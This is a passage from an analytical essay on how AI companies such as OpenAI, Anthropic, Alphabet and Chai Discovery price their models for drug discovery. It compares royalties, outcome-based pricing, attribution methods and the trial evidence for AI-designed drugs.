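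OpenAI may also have made the deals simply to win business customers, who by April provided 40% of its revenue. The Daily Upside presented the Novo agreement as part of that effort. Selling AI to a large drug company for use in all its departments brings in money immediately, whether or not the company's drugs succeed.

### Rosalind and Orchestra Bio

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind two days after The Daily Upside's report on Novo. Besides Amgen and Moderna, the first users included the Allen Institute, a research organisation, according to Bloomberg Law. OpenAI could most easily introduce a royalty with a new, specialised model like this one.

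OpenAI's published test results show a useful but uneven advantage for GPT-Rosalind. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that the model beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, which tests research work such as searching the literature and planning experiments. It improved most at designing the DNA and enzymes needed to copy a gene. OpenAI also worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, to test how well the model could predict what unpublished RNA sequences would do. Its best answer out of ten attempts ranked above 95% of past scores by human experts.

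Dyno's data was unpublished, so the model could not have seen the answers in training, and the test was fair in that respect. But picking the best of ten attempts favours the model, and predicting what a piece of RNA does is far from developing a working medicine. A customer could reasonably pay more for Rosalind on these results, but they would not justify giving OpenAI a share of a drug's sales.

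OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio on 20 October 2026. Orchestra's software lets scientists give AI agents tasks such as monitoring studies, tracking timelines and spotting likely delays, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*. OpenAI planned to combine the software with Rosalind, which had by then grown from one model into a suite of models and tools. OpenAI said in its announcement that it wanted to help scientists both make discoveries and manage the work of turning them into treatments.

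The purchase partly answers Albergotti, because Orchestra deals with the years after discovery, when most of the time and money is spent. But it did not give OpenAI an interest in any customer's drug. OpenAI owns Orchestra's software and can charge for it, but a drug company that uses it to run a trial has no more reason to pay OpenAI a royalty than it would have to pay one to the maker of its spreadsheet software.

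### Anthropic's own drugs

Anthropic has chosen to own some drug programmes outright. In April it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that had been working in secret, for stock reportedly worth $400 million. In July it bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one employee. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) compared this to a shovel seller who starts buying mining claims.

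Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was working on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy that affect children. He used Anthropic's model Claude to manage contracts, shipments and experiments with 11 outside laboratories, and took one candidate treatment from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months. The early results were positive. Tranbarger now works at Anthropic, which expects that human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, according to Wallstreetcn journalist Long Yue in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

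Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that the company had also built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). In September the company said that Claude had helped discover a previously unknown enzyme system, though Mills noted that some scientists thought the company had exaggerated the finding.

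A company that owns its drugs keeps all the income and pays for all the failures. It does not have to negotiate a royalty, prove what its model contributed or check a customer's sales. Anthropic's first projects are unlikely to earn much. According to The Decoder, the company said it would work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, partly because the experience would help it build better models. Yet its prospectus stressed AI's potential to cure diseases, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presented this as a way to sustain the company's growth.

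A supplier that owns drugs may also compete with its customers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* said the programmes might worry customers for this reason, though Anthropic's focus on neglected diseases should limit the concern. Bristol Myers Squibb, at least, was not put off, as it was the last of six organisations to join the research partnerships described in Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) and planned to expand the work in 2027.

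In describing the six partnerships, Long gives many results but no payment terms. The work is varied. For Divergence Labs, Claude took roughly a month to produce about 35,000 antibody designs for treating food allergies, and early tests found 20 that could strip the molecule behind the allergic reaction from immune cells. For Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and another 7 they had missed, and cut the review from more than 25 hours to less than 3.

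A royalty would make some sense for Divergence, where the model designed the molecules, but very little for Enveda, where the benefit is 22 saved hours of a chemist's time. That time has an obvious price, which does not depend on whether the drug sells. A large part of what drug companies bought from general-purpose model makers in 2026, including much of Novo's agreement, was closer to the work at Enveda.

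### How Google charges

Google's parent company, Alphabet, sells AI to drug companies through two businesses that charge in different ways. Google Cloud supplies general AI models and agents. Darwin Research reported that the American drugmaker Merck planned to invest up to $1 billion in a partnership with Google Cloud, covering research, manufacturing, sales and office work. Merck pays Google for a service, and the announcement mentioned cash but not royalties.

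Isomorphic Labs is the Alphabet business whose contracts, with Lilly and Novartis, include royalties. It raised $5 billion in November 2026 and signed a research deal with Merck two days later, according to Capsul News, the newsletter that published Ellis-Taitt's article. Alphabet therefore uses royalties only at the company that designs molecules, and charges customers of its general models for what they use.

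OpenAI could copy this division by setting up its own specialist company, which would have a specialist's costs. Customers who wanted only ChatGPT would then have less to fear.

### Chai Discovery sells only models

Chai Discovery is an unusual specialist because it has no drugs of its own. It licenses its models to drug companies and builds custom versions from their private data. By October 2026 it had signed six partners in nine months: Lilly, Pfizer, Novartis, argenx, Bristol Myers Squibb and GSK. It had almost 40 employees and no sales team, according to Wallstreetcn.

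Chai's models design antibodies, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. In Chai's own tests on 52 targets, its second model, Chai-2, found a working design for about half of them in at most 20 attempts each. Christopher Austin, who oversees research technology at GSK, read the paper in September 2025 and did not believe it. GSK then ran its own test, in which it picked the targets, Chai sent only the designs, and GSK's scientists made and tested the proteins in their laboratory. They found designs that worked for every target, and GSK signed a contract in October 2026, about a year after the first meeting.

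The test was good evidence of value because GSK controlled the targets and the experiments, and Chai could not hide its failures. But it took eight months to get from the start of the test to a contract, and the product does only one thing. A general model that helps with hundreds of tasks would be much harder to test this way.

Little is public about what Chai's customers pay. Pfizer's deal is a licence agreement (Pharmaceutical Business Review, *Pfizer signs licence agreement with Chai for AI drug discovery*), and Lilly's provides for the two companies to build an exclusive model together. Wallstreetcn mentioned no fees, milestone payments or royalties. Chai could have negotiated payments that depend on success, since a company can earn royalties on another company's drugs without having its own.

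Its co-founder and chief executive, Joshua Meier, has nevertheless defended selling software as a business. People in the industry have long believed that drug companies will pay only so much for software, and that the larger profits come from owning part of a drug. According to Wallstreetcn's paraphrase, Meier argues that AI now creates far more value in drug discovery than earlier software did, and that this will overturn many fixed ideas about pricing.

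Like Friar, Meier thinks AI's value in drug research far exceeds its cost, but he does not conclude that the supplier needs a share of the drug. If a model saves GSK $50 million, Chai can ask for a $10 million licence fee. GSK knows the price in advance, and Chai gets its money this year instead of in the late 2030s.

The record of older software companies supports the sceptics. Schrödinger already sells to all 20 of the largest drug companies, yet Chai's valuation in July was 19 times Schrödinger's 2025 software revenue. Chai's investors must expect drug companies to pay much more for its models than they have paid for Schrödinger's software, or expect Chai to ask for a share of the drugs after all.

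## Charging only for results, and measuring what the AI contributed

A model maker can tie its pay to results without taking a share of a drug's sales. Under outcome-based pricing, it agrees a price for a defined result, such as a settled complaint, and charges only when its AI delivers one. This was the last item in Friar's January list and the one OpenAI has since reportedly tried with customers.

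Charging only for results is easy to confuse with other charges. Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month and resolves 600 of them. Each conversation uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which the retailer could buy at OpenAI's July 2026 price for GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Charge | What the retailer pays for | Bill if the agent settles 600 | Bill if it settles 300 |
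|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-based | Tokens | $64 | $64 |
| Per task | Each conversation, at $2 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Outcome-based | Each settled conversation, at 99 cents | $594 | $297 |
| Royalty | 0.1% of sales of $1 million | $1,000 | $1,000, unless unhappy shoppers buy less |

Only the outcome-based bill falls directly when the agent does worse. The software company Salesforce first set the $2 charge for its Agentforce agents, and it applied whether or not they solved the problem (Luis A., 2026, *OpenAI cambia las reglas*). After customers complained that the charge was expensive and hard to predict, Salesforce offered to charge for each action the agent took, which still did not depend on the result.

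The table also suggests why a model maker might want to sell results. The tokens cost about a tenth of what the retailer pays for the settled conversations. The difference has to cover the software around the model, the failures and the seller's profit, but a company that sells only tokens gets none of it.

### What counts as a resolved request

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023 and charges 99 cents for each result. Customers were wary of the price at first. In a thread on Intercom's forum, *Thoughts on Fin pricing* (2023), one user objected that $1.90 per resolution would pay for a human agent. Another understood the pricing to be "at cost". If that was right, Intercom would have lost money on each 99-cent resolution until its costs fell.

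Fin's billing rules work roughly as follows:

1. The agent must give an actual answer. Replying to a greeting does not count, and neither does asking a question that the customer ignores.
2. If the customer writes something like "that helped", Intercom records a confirmed resolution and charges for it.
3. If the customer writes nothing for 24 hours after the answer, Intercom records an assumed resolution and charges the same amount.
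4. If the customer asks for more help or for a person, there is no charge.
5. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom takes the charge off the bill, even in a later month.

Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks.

The third rule is the weakest, because people also go quiet when they give up. Intercom acknowledges that it bills when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If 60 of the retailer's 600 settled conversations ended this way, the retailer would be paying $1.10 for each solved problem. It gets a refund for a returning customer only if the customer comes back to the same conversation. If the customer phones the shop instead, the charge presumably stands.

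Even Intercom, which sells Fin, has found the rules for billing it hard to describe. The payments company Stripe wrote in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms the answer worked, which is stricter than the actual rule. Intercom told customers at an event that it would not bill for a conversation if a human colleague replied after Fin. In fact, a colleague's reply makes no difference unless the customer has asked for more help. A forum user called bosbeest, who thought the billing was already fixed, started the thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* to ask Intercom to stop assuming that Fin had solved the problem when staff later wrote to the customer in the same chat. Intercom corrected its earlier statement in the thread.

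Intercom has also widened what it charges for. According to its *Understanding Fin outcomes*, a billable outcome now includes a handoff to a person, if Fin reached it by following a procedure the business set up. In sales, Intercom charges when Fin decides whether a prospect is worth pursuing, whichever way it decides. These outcomes may all be useful to the business, but they are further from the original promise of a solved problem. A customer signing an outcome-based contract should check the definition of an outcome as carefully as its price.

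Zendesk, a competitor, waits longer than Fin does, counting a conversation as resolved only after 72 hours of inactivity and only if an AI evaluation confirms that the agent's answer was relevant, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Luis A. reported that outside estimates put the price at $1.20 to $1.50 per resolution for customers who commit to a volume. The evaluation should catch some of the answers that Fin's silence rule would let through, but Zendesk runs the evaluation and also bills for the resolutions.

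Salesforce now sells a support agent on similar terms and promises not to charge if the customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy". This is the most generous of the three rules and the hardest to apply, because an unhappy customer may write nothing.

### Why suppliers accept the risk

Intercom had practical reasons for charging this way. Its main product costs a fixed amount per employee, or "seat". Aisling O'Reilly, its head of pricing, told Stripe that a company with 1,000 support staff might eventually need only 200 if Fin worked well, so Intercom would sell fewer seats. Intercom considered charging for each conversation, but in early 2023 customers hesitated to pay for something that might not work.

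Outcome-based pricing moved that risk to Intercom. Customers still could not predict their bills, because nobody knew how many questions would arrive or how many Fin would resolve. Intercom therefore let them buy a year's worth of resolutions in advance, so a tax business, for example, could use most of its allowance in April.

A supplier that charges only for successes must also recover the cost of its failures, so its break-even price is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Salesforce's agent has resolved 70% of the 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site. At that rate, a supplier that spends $1 per attempt must charge about $1.43 per success to break even, which is manageable.

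There seems to be no reliable count of AI suppliers that price this way. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* described Salesforce and "a host of other AI providers" as only beginning to try it. *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that Sierra and Fin, which Salesforce was buying for $3.6 billion, already charged by result, while Adobe, HubSpot and Zendesk were moving in that direction. Palantir, which builds custom data systems for large organisations, has mixed fixed, usage and outcome fees for years. These examples show that the practice has spread beyond start-ups, but not its market share.

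Some suppliers go further than charging per task. Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, promises business customers up to $10 million in credits if the work it delivers is worth less than they paid. This limits the customer's loss without giving Cognition a share of any gain. Salesforce will negotiate contracts based on extra sales or money saved. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, contrasted charging $2 for making a number of calls with charging $2 for bringing the customer $20 or $40 of extra revenue. The second charge would be 5% to 10% of the gain, which is full value sharing.

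### OpenAI's trials

The Information reported on 30 August 2026 that OpenAI had in recent months begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completed tasks such as handling support requests. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to 机器之心. OpenAI had not revealed the customers, the prices or how it decided that a task was complete. Luis A. thought the company was probably negotiating each contract separately.

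Friar confirmed the general point soon afterwards at a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco, saying that OpenAI was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes rather than use (Hu, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*, Reuters). Reuters wrote in the report, dated 8 September, that she spoke on Monday, but the conference opened on Tuesday the 8th, so she probably spoke that day.

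OpenAI was still charging for tokens. Friar told the same audience that cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% had helped raise its use roughly tenfold. Ten times the use at a fifth of the price would double the model's revenue.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, expects a much broader change. In an interview promoted by Sierra, he explained why he considers outcome-based pricing the future of software business models. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents and charges only for tasks they complete successfully, according to Farnam Street. He therefore has experience with this pricing and a commercial interest in its spread. O'Reilly shares that commercial interest, and told Stripe that companies still charging purely by token in two years would be "the outliers".

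The trials cover only a small part of what Friar described in her January post. She wrote about fields such as drug discovery and energy, but the one example in the August report is customer support. Unlike a royalty, a fixed price per task also does not rise with the customer's gains. News summaries sometimes missed this difference. Briefly's *OpenAI's CFO laid out new revenue sources to fund all that compute* described Friar's licensing idea as payment for "measurable outcomes", although her example was a share of a drug's sales.

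### Friar's scorecard for AI spending

Between the January post and these trials, Friar proposed a way for customers to judge whether AI was worth its cost. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), which she published on 17 July, calls the measure "useful intelligence per dollar" and asks four questions:

- How much useful work does the AI complete?
- What does each successful task cost?
- How often can people rely on the result?
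- Does each dollar buy more work as use grows?

Many customers doubted that AI was worth the money. CIO Dive cited a January PwC survey in which 56% of chief executives had seen no significant financial benefit from AI, and only 12% had seen both lower costs and higher revenue. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) presented the scorecard as OpenAI's response to companies sending more of their work to cheaper models.

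To answer the second question, the customer adds up the full cost of the work, including staff time, checks and repeated attempts, and divides it by the number of tasks that met the required standard. Suppose a legal team uses a cheap model to review 100 contracts. It spends $50 on the model and $5,950 on lawyers' corrections, and 80 reviews meet the standard, so each acceptable review costs $75. A better model costs $500, ten times as much, but the lawyers' corrections cost only $3,100 and 90 reviews meet the standard, so each acceptable review costs $40.

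This is a sensible correction to comparing token prices, and it also suits a company that sells expensive models. But the formula measures only the cost of completed work, with no baseline to show what difference the AI made. If the lawyers could have reviewed the contracts without AI for $38 each, the better model would look like a great improvement while costing their company money. OpenAI does suggest tracking how much time AI saves people, which implies a comparison with working without it, but the formula doesn't include one.

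### Why discoveries are harder to price

To charge fairly for a discovery, a supplier would need to know how much of its value came from the AI. Establishing this is called attribution. The usual standard is counterfactual, so the model's contribution is the value of the actual result minus the value of the result the customer would have had without the model.

In customer support, without the AI, a human agent would usually have given the same answer, and O'Reilly said that customers often have a good idea of what that costs. Each case is small and ends within days, and a business handles thousands of them, so errors in individual cases matter little.

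The value of a discovery takes much longer to establish, and most attempts fail. In the earlier illustration, a third of research projects produced a drug candidate after three years, and a tenth of candidates won approval, with sales starting in year 11 of trials. Only one project in 30 would therefore succeed, and its first sales would come about 14 years after it began. A supplier that spent $1 on AI at the start and took a single payment at the first sale would have to charge about $114 to break even at a discount rate of 10% a year, compared with $1.43 for the support agent.

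A separate problem is that a result can have many possible causes, even when it comes quickly. 机器之心 gives the example of a company whose sales rise by 20% in the three months after it adopts AI. The AI may have helped, but so may a new product, an advertising campaign or the season. The outlet also notes that Stripe's guide to outcome-based pricing advises suppliers to agree on the rules of attribution in advance to avoid this dispute.

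OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own work. Hu reported that Friar told the Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI had used its models in developing its Jalapeno chip, and that the design was ready for the factory within nine months. Measuring the models' contribution would require knowing how long the same engineers would have taken without them.

### Two models, private data and a lucky test

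Suppose a small drug company has ten years of unpublished data on which molecules can enter the brain. An OpenAI model reads the scientific literature and proposes a protein to target in a rare form of epilepsy. An Anthropic model uses the company's data to design 200 molecules, all of which look weak in the planned laboratory test. Then a faulty incubator keeps one batch too warm over a weekend, and one molecule has a strong effect that the chemists decide to investigate. When the molecule eventually enters clinical trials, the company values it at $100 million.

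Under the counterfactual test, a contribution is worth whatever value the company would not have had without it. If the company needed both models, the data and the accident, removing any one of them would leave it with nothing. Each contribution is therefore worth $100 million, the full value of the drug, and together they add up to four times that value.

If each model could have done the other's job, the test gives the opposite result and puts both contributions at zero. Without OpenAI's model, the company would have asked Anthropic's to propose a protein and reached the same drug. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's model, even though the company would not have reached the drug without at least one of the two.

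Game theory has a standard way to make the shares add up, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each contributor's share is the value it adds when the contributors join the project one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. The table applies this method to the $100 million.

| Contributor | Both models necessary | Either model sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | $25 million | $8.3 million |
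| Anthropic's model | $25 million | $8.3 million |
| The company's data | $25 million | $41.7 million |
| The accident | $25 million | $41.7 million |

The company would presumably keep the share of the value credited to the accident, because it owned the incubator and paid the chemists who noticed the result. OpenAI's share depends mostly on whether a rival's model could have done the same work, which also gives a customer bargaining power.

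The calculation's accuracy depends on answers to "what if" questions that nobody can check, so lawyers for each side would have plenty to dispute. The company could ask Anthropic's model for a target afterwards, but the version it had used might no longer be available, and a newer one might have been trained on published papers about the discovery. The company also couldn't repeat the accident and expect the same luck.

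Luck also makes the models look more decisive after a success than they were. Suppose using them raised the chance of finding such a drug from 1% to 3%. Over many similar projects, two of every three successes would be due to the models. But no one could tell which two, so a company with a single drug couldn't use that average to determine whether the models were responsible for it.

### Workable substitutes

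A contract can avoid most of these arguments by paying for something easier to observe than the model's true contribution.

One option is a fee per validated candidate, such as $500,000 for each molecule that reaches an agreed strength in a test run by the customer or an independent laboratory. The supplier gets its money within months and does not need a share of the drug. GSK's trial of Chai Discovery's models, in which GSK chose the targets and ran the experiments, shows that such a test is practical. However, a supplier paid this way has a strong incentive to design molecules that pass the test, even if they are likely to fail later for reasons the test does not cover. In the epilepsy case, all 200 molecules failed the planned test, so under a strict contract neither model maker would earn anything for a drug worth $100 million.

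Another option is a pre-agreed share, a royalty on any drug from a named project. If both suppliers were due 1% and the epilepsy drug had annual sales of $500 million, each would receive $5 million a year, and nobody would have to decide whose idea had mattered. The two sides would still have to guess at the model's importance, but they would do it before either knew whether the project would succeed, which should make agreement easier. But the customer would owe the royalty even if the model turned out to be useless.

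The third substitute, a comparison group, comes closest to measuring what would have happened without the model. The customer randomly assigns some work to teams with the model and some to teams without it, and pays according to the average difference in results. A support department could do this in a day or two. If the model raised the share of solved problems from 60% to 70%, about 360 conversations in each group would usually be enough to detect the improvement.

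Comparing drug candidates developed with and without the model would not work for drug approvals, which are far too rare. Detecting a rise in the approval rate from 10% to 20% would take about 200 candidates in each group, and even a large drug company has only dozens. Scientists assigned to work without the model might also use a rival's. The method could work for earlier steps that chemists repeat hundreds of times, such as predicting which molecules will dissolve, but the customer would then be paying for better predictions rather than for a drug.

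| Substitute | When the supplier gets paid | Payment in the epilepsy case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per validated candidate | After the agreed test, often within months | Nothing, because the planned test failed | Rewards passing the test |
| Pre-agreed share | After sales begin | $5 million a year to each supplier | Ignores actual contribution |
| Comparison group | After enough cases for a reliable average | None for this drug alone | Needs many similar cases |

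Comparison groups would work much better in energy, another of the fields in Friar's January post. The owner of a gas-fired power station could let a model adjust the controls on randomly chosen days and compare the fuel burned per unit of electricity with that on other days. Within a few months, the owner would have a good estimate of the saving and could pay the model maker an agreed share.

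## Whether a model maker can obtain a share of its customers' gains

A model maker cannot charge a well-informed customer more than its model adds over the next best alternative, because at a higher price the customer would do better with the alternative. A customer can therefore gain a great deal from AI while the maker of any one model gets very little of that gain.

Suppose a drug company is searching for a molecule that would be worth $100 million on entering clinical trials. It has a 10% chance of finding one with OpenAI's model and a 9.5% chance with a rival's model, which the rival sells at cost.

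1. With OpenAI's model, the search is worth $10 million on average.
2. With the rival's model, it is worth $9.5 million.
3. The most OpenAI can charge above the rival's price is the difference, $0.5 million, or 5% of the expected value.

In general:

Maximum premium = value of the discovery × (chance with the model − chance with the best alternative)

This limits how much OpenAI can get, but not the form of payment. It could charge the $0.5 million as a fee, or charge nothing extra at first and collect $5 million if the search succeeds. In the earlier illustration, a 2% royalty on a drug entering trials was worth about $4.7 million, so even a narrow lead could in principle let OpenAI charge a small royalty.

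OpenAI would get that much only if it won the whole difference. If the two companies split it equally, the royalty would be about 1%. The drug company would also have to believe in the lead, which nobody could prove, because a fair test to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 9.5% one would take about 55,000 searches with each model.

### What would raise the limit

The table changes the example in four ways.

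| Situation | Chance with OpenAI | Chance with the alternative | Maximum premium | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 10% | 9.5% | $0.5 million | 5% |
| No comparable model elsewhere | 10% | 4% | $6 million | 60% |
| Only OpenAI trains a model on the customer's data | 12% | 9.5% | $2.5 million | 21% |
| The rival trains on the same data | 12% | 11.5% | $0.5 million | 4% |
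| Switching to the rival costs $2 million | 10% | 9.5% | $2.5 million | 25% |

An exclusive model would help OpenAI most, but only while it stayed exclusive. A customer that expected a rival model to catch up in a year could wait. At a discount rate of 10%, a year's delay would cut the value of the search from $10 million to about $9.1 million, so OpenAI could charge a premium of only about $0.9 million, unless the customer feared that a competitor would find the molecule first.

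OpenAI could also create exclusivity by signing a contract to supply only one drug company, but it would then lose the others' business. If ten companies would each have paid a $0.5 million premium, the favoured one would have to pay $5 million to make the contract worthwhile for OpenAI.

Custom training raises the limit only if the rival cannot offer it too. The data belong to the customer, which can give them to both suppliers and compare the results. A drug company that lets OpenAI train a special model should therefore keep the right to use the data elsewhere.

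High switching costs explain Armstrong's warning about dependence. The $2 million might cover rebuilding software, retraining staff and repeating quality checks. Because leaving would be expensive, OpenAI could charge more than the rival even if its model were no better. But the customer pays the switching cost only once. If it plans ten searches, the cost raises the limit on the premium for each by $0.2 million, to $0.7 million, or 7%. A customer that has not yet committed can also ask for a price cap or keep a second supplier.

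### How close the rivals were in 2026

Prices in the second half of 2026 suggest that leads were short. The table shows prices per million input and output tokens and draws on a timeline by the data scientist Max Woolf (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Date | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | $0.20 / $1.20 |
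| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 / $30 for three months | $4 / $20 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases its top model, GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; Opus 5 had cost $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 |

Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that the two releases of 22 September came within hours of each other. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra in his own use. If he was right, OpenAI was selling its best model's performance for a fifth of the price less than four weeks after that model's launch.

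Woolf blamed the price war partly on how easily programmers can switch, since they can try another company's model on their code by changing one setting. He concluded that "there is little moat". OpenAI and Anthropic also faced pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies can sell access to it and none can charge much above cost. Woolf noted that without the July price cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. By late September the new version of Luna cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, less than most of the Chinese models listed in Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

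OpenAI gave a different explanation for the cuts in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), saying it was passing on savings from running its models more efficiently. Both explanations are probably true, because lower costs make a price cut possible and competition makes it hard to avoid. A company without rivals might also have cut Luna's price, since use of Luna rose about tenfold afterwards.

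Customers will still pay more for quality. Astra's tokens cost 100 times as much as those of GPT-6 Luna. Woolf also cited figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, showing that the average cost of a token had fallen to 43% of its April level while total spending rose. But customers were paying by use, so a better model did not have to stay ahead for long to justify its price, whereas a royalty would continue for years after the model had lost its lead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI said that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier and did a task that had cost a dollar for about 6 cents.

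Most of this evidence concerns programming and office work. A specialised model such as GPT-Rosalind might keep its lead longer in biology, where good data are scarce. Even there, Novo Nordisk was working with both OpenAI and Anthropic by September.

### Albergotti's argument about trials

Albergotti predicted that drug companies would reject a royalty. His argument has five steps:

1. AI can propose plenty of safe molecules.
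2. They do better in phase 1 but are no more likely to win approval.
3. Trials therefore hold medicine back more than discovery does.
4. AI can do little about this.
5. A drug company therefore has no more reason to pay OpenAI a royalty than Stephen King has to pay one for Microsoft Word.

The first step has good support. Santoro (2026), writing for the economics site ProMarket, reported that Insilico Medicine says it can go from choosing a target to a finished candidate in about 18 months for roughly $2.6 million, work that used to take four to six years. He added that so many firms can now design molecules that competition is driving down the returns.

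The second step is wrong as Albergotti states it. If drugs pass phase 1 more often and then do as well as others in later trials, they are more likely to win approval. Santoro cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI roughly doubles a molecule's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. That estimate assumes that AI-designed drugs will do as well as others in phase 3, the large final trials.

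The figures behind it come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues of drugs from AI-focused companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works in patients. With only ten drugs in phase 2, the true success rate for that phase could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

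The right baseline for the 40% is unclear. BCG treated the figure as ordinary, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cited an industry average of 29% from the research firm PitchBook, and by that measure 40% would be a clear improvement.

Newer data show a similar pattern. The research institute of IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, compared small drug companies' AI-enabled programmes with similar programmes that did not use AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that the AI group's recent phase 1 success rate was 75%, substantially higher than the other group's. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare. Roland warned that the sample was small and that industry-wide success rates had not changed.

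Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether the biological idea behind it was right. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concluded from the results that AI has improved the molecules but not yet the biological ideas behind them. AI may deserve less credit even for the phase 1 results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a warning from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes involve well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

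### How much better candidates are worth

Albergotti's third step is only partly right, because phase 1 is the cheapest stage. Santoro gave average costs of about $4 million for a phase 1 trial, $13 million for phase 2 and at least $20 million for phase 3. If 40% of drugs pass phase 2 and AI raises the phase 1 success rate from 50% to 85%, 34 of every 100 candidates would reach phase 3 instead of 20. But the company would have to pay for 35 more phase 2 trials, so its total spending per drug that completes phase 3 would fall by only 11%, from $72.5 million to about $64 million. If AI instead raised the phase 2 success rate by the same proportion, from 40% to 68%, spending per drug would fall by 30%, to about $51 million.

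A large company with many candidates would therefore get a modest saving from better molecules. A small company with one candidate would gain much more, because its chance of reaching phase 3 would rise by 70% and it has no other molecule to try. Albergotti's argument is stronger for the large company, which is the kind of customer Weil said OpenAI had in mind.

### Drugs in the last stage of trials

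No drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reported that only 8 of the 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, by one count, had completed phase 2.

The AI-aided drug closest to approval is Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for the rival drug deucravacitinib (Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*). The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined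 machine learning with physics-based simulations. Schrödinger, which co-founded Nimbus, received part of the price as a shareholder when Takeda bought the drug.

Insilico's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, has a better claim to the label because AI found both the target and the molecule. In a small phase 2 trial, patients on the drug could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. A phase 3 trial of about 320 patients should show whether the effect lasts for a year. Other AI drugs have failed at the stage that worries Albergotti. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the treatment did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

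### Stronger models and scarce capital

These trials are a poor guide to what current models can do. In the count of 117 drugs, the typical company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first trial, so many of the drugs reaching phase 2 in 2026 began with AI that is now outdated. Newer models might choose better targets or predict which patients will respond. Santoro considered it an open question whether they would, and wrote that a company that made "even a dent" in failures for lack of efficacy would capture far more value than another company that designs molecules.

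If that happens, Albergotti's fourth step fails. But OpenAI would gain little if its rivals improved at the same rate. Suppose OpenAI's model raised the chance of success in the first example to 20% and the rival's raised it to 19.5%. The search's expected value would double, but OpenAI's maximum premium would still be $0.5 million, now only 2.5% of that value. The drug company, and perhaps its patients, would get the rest.

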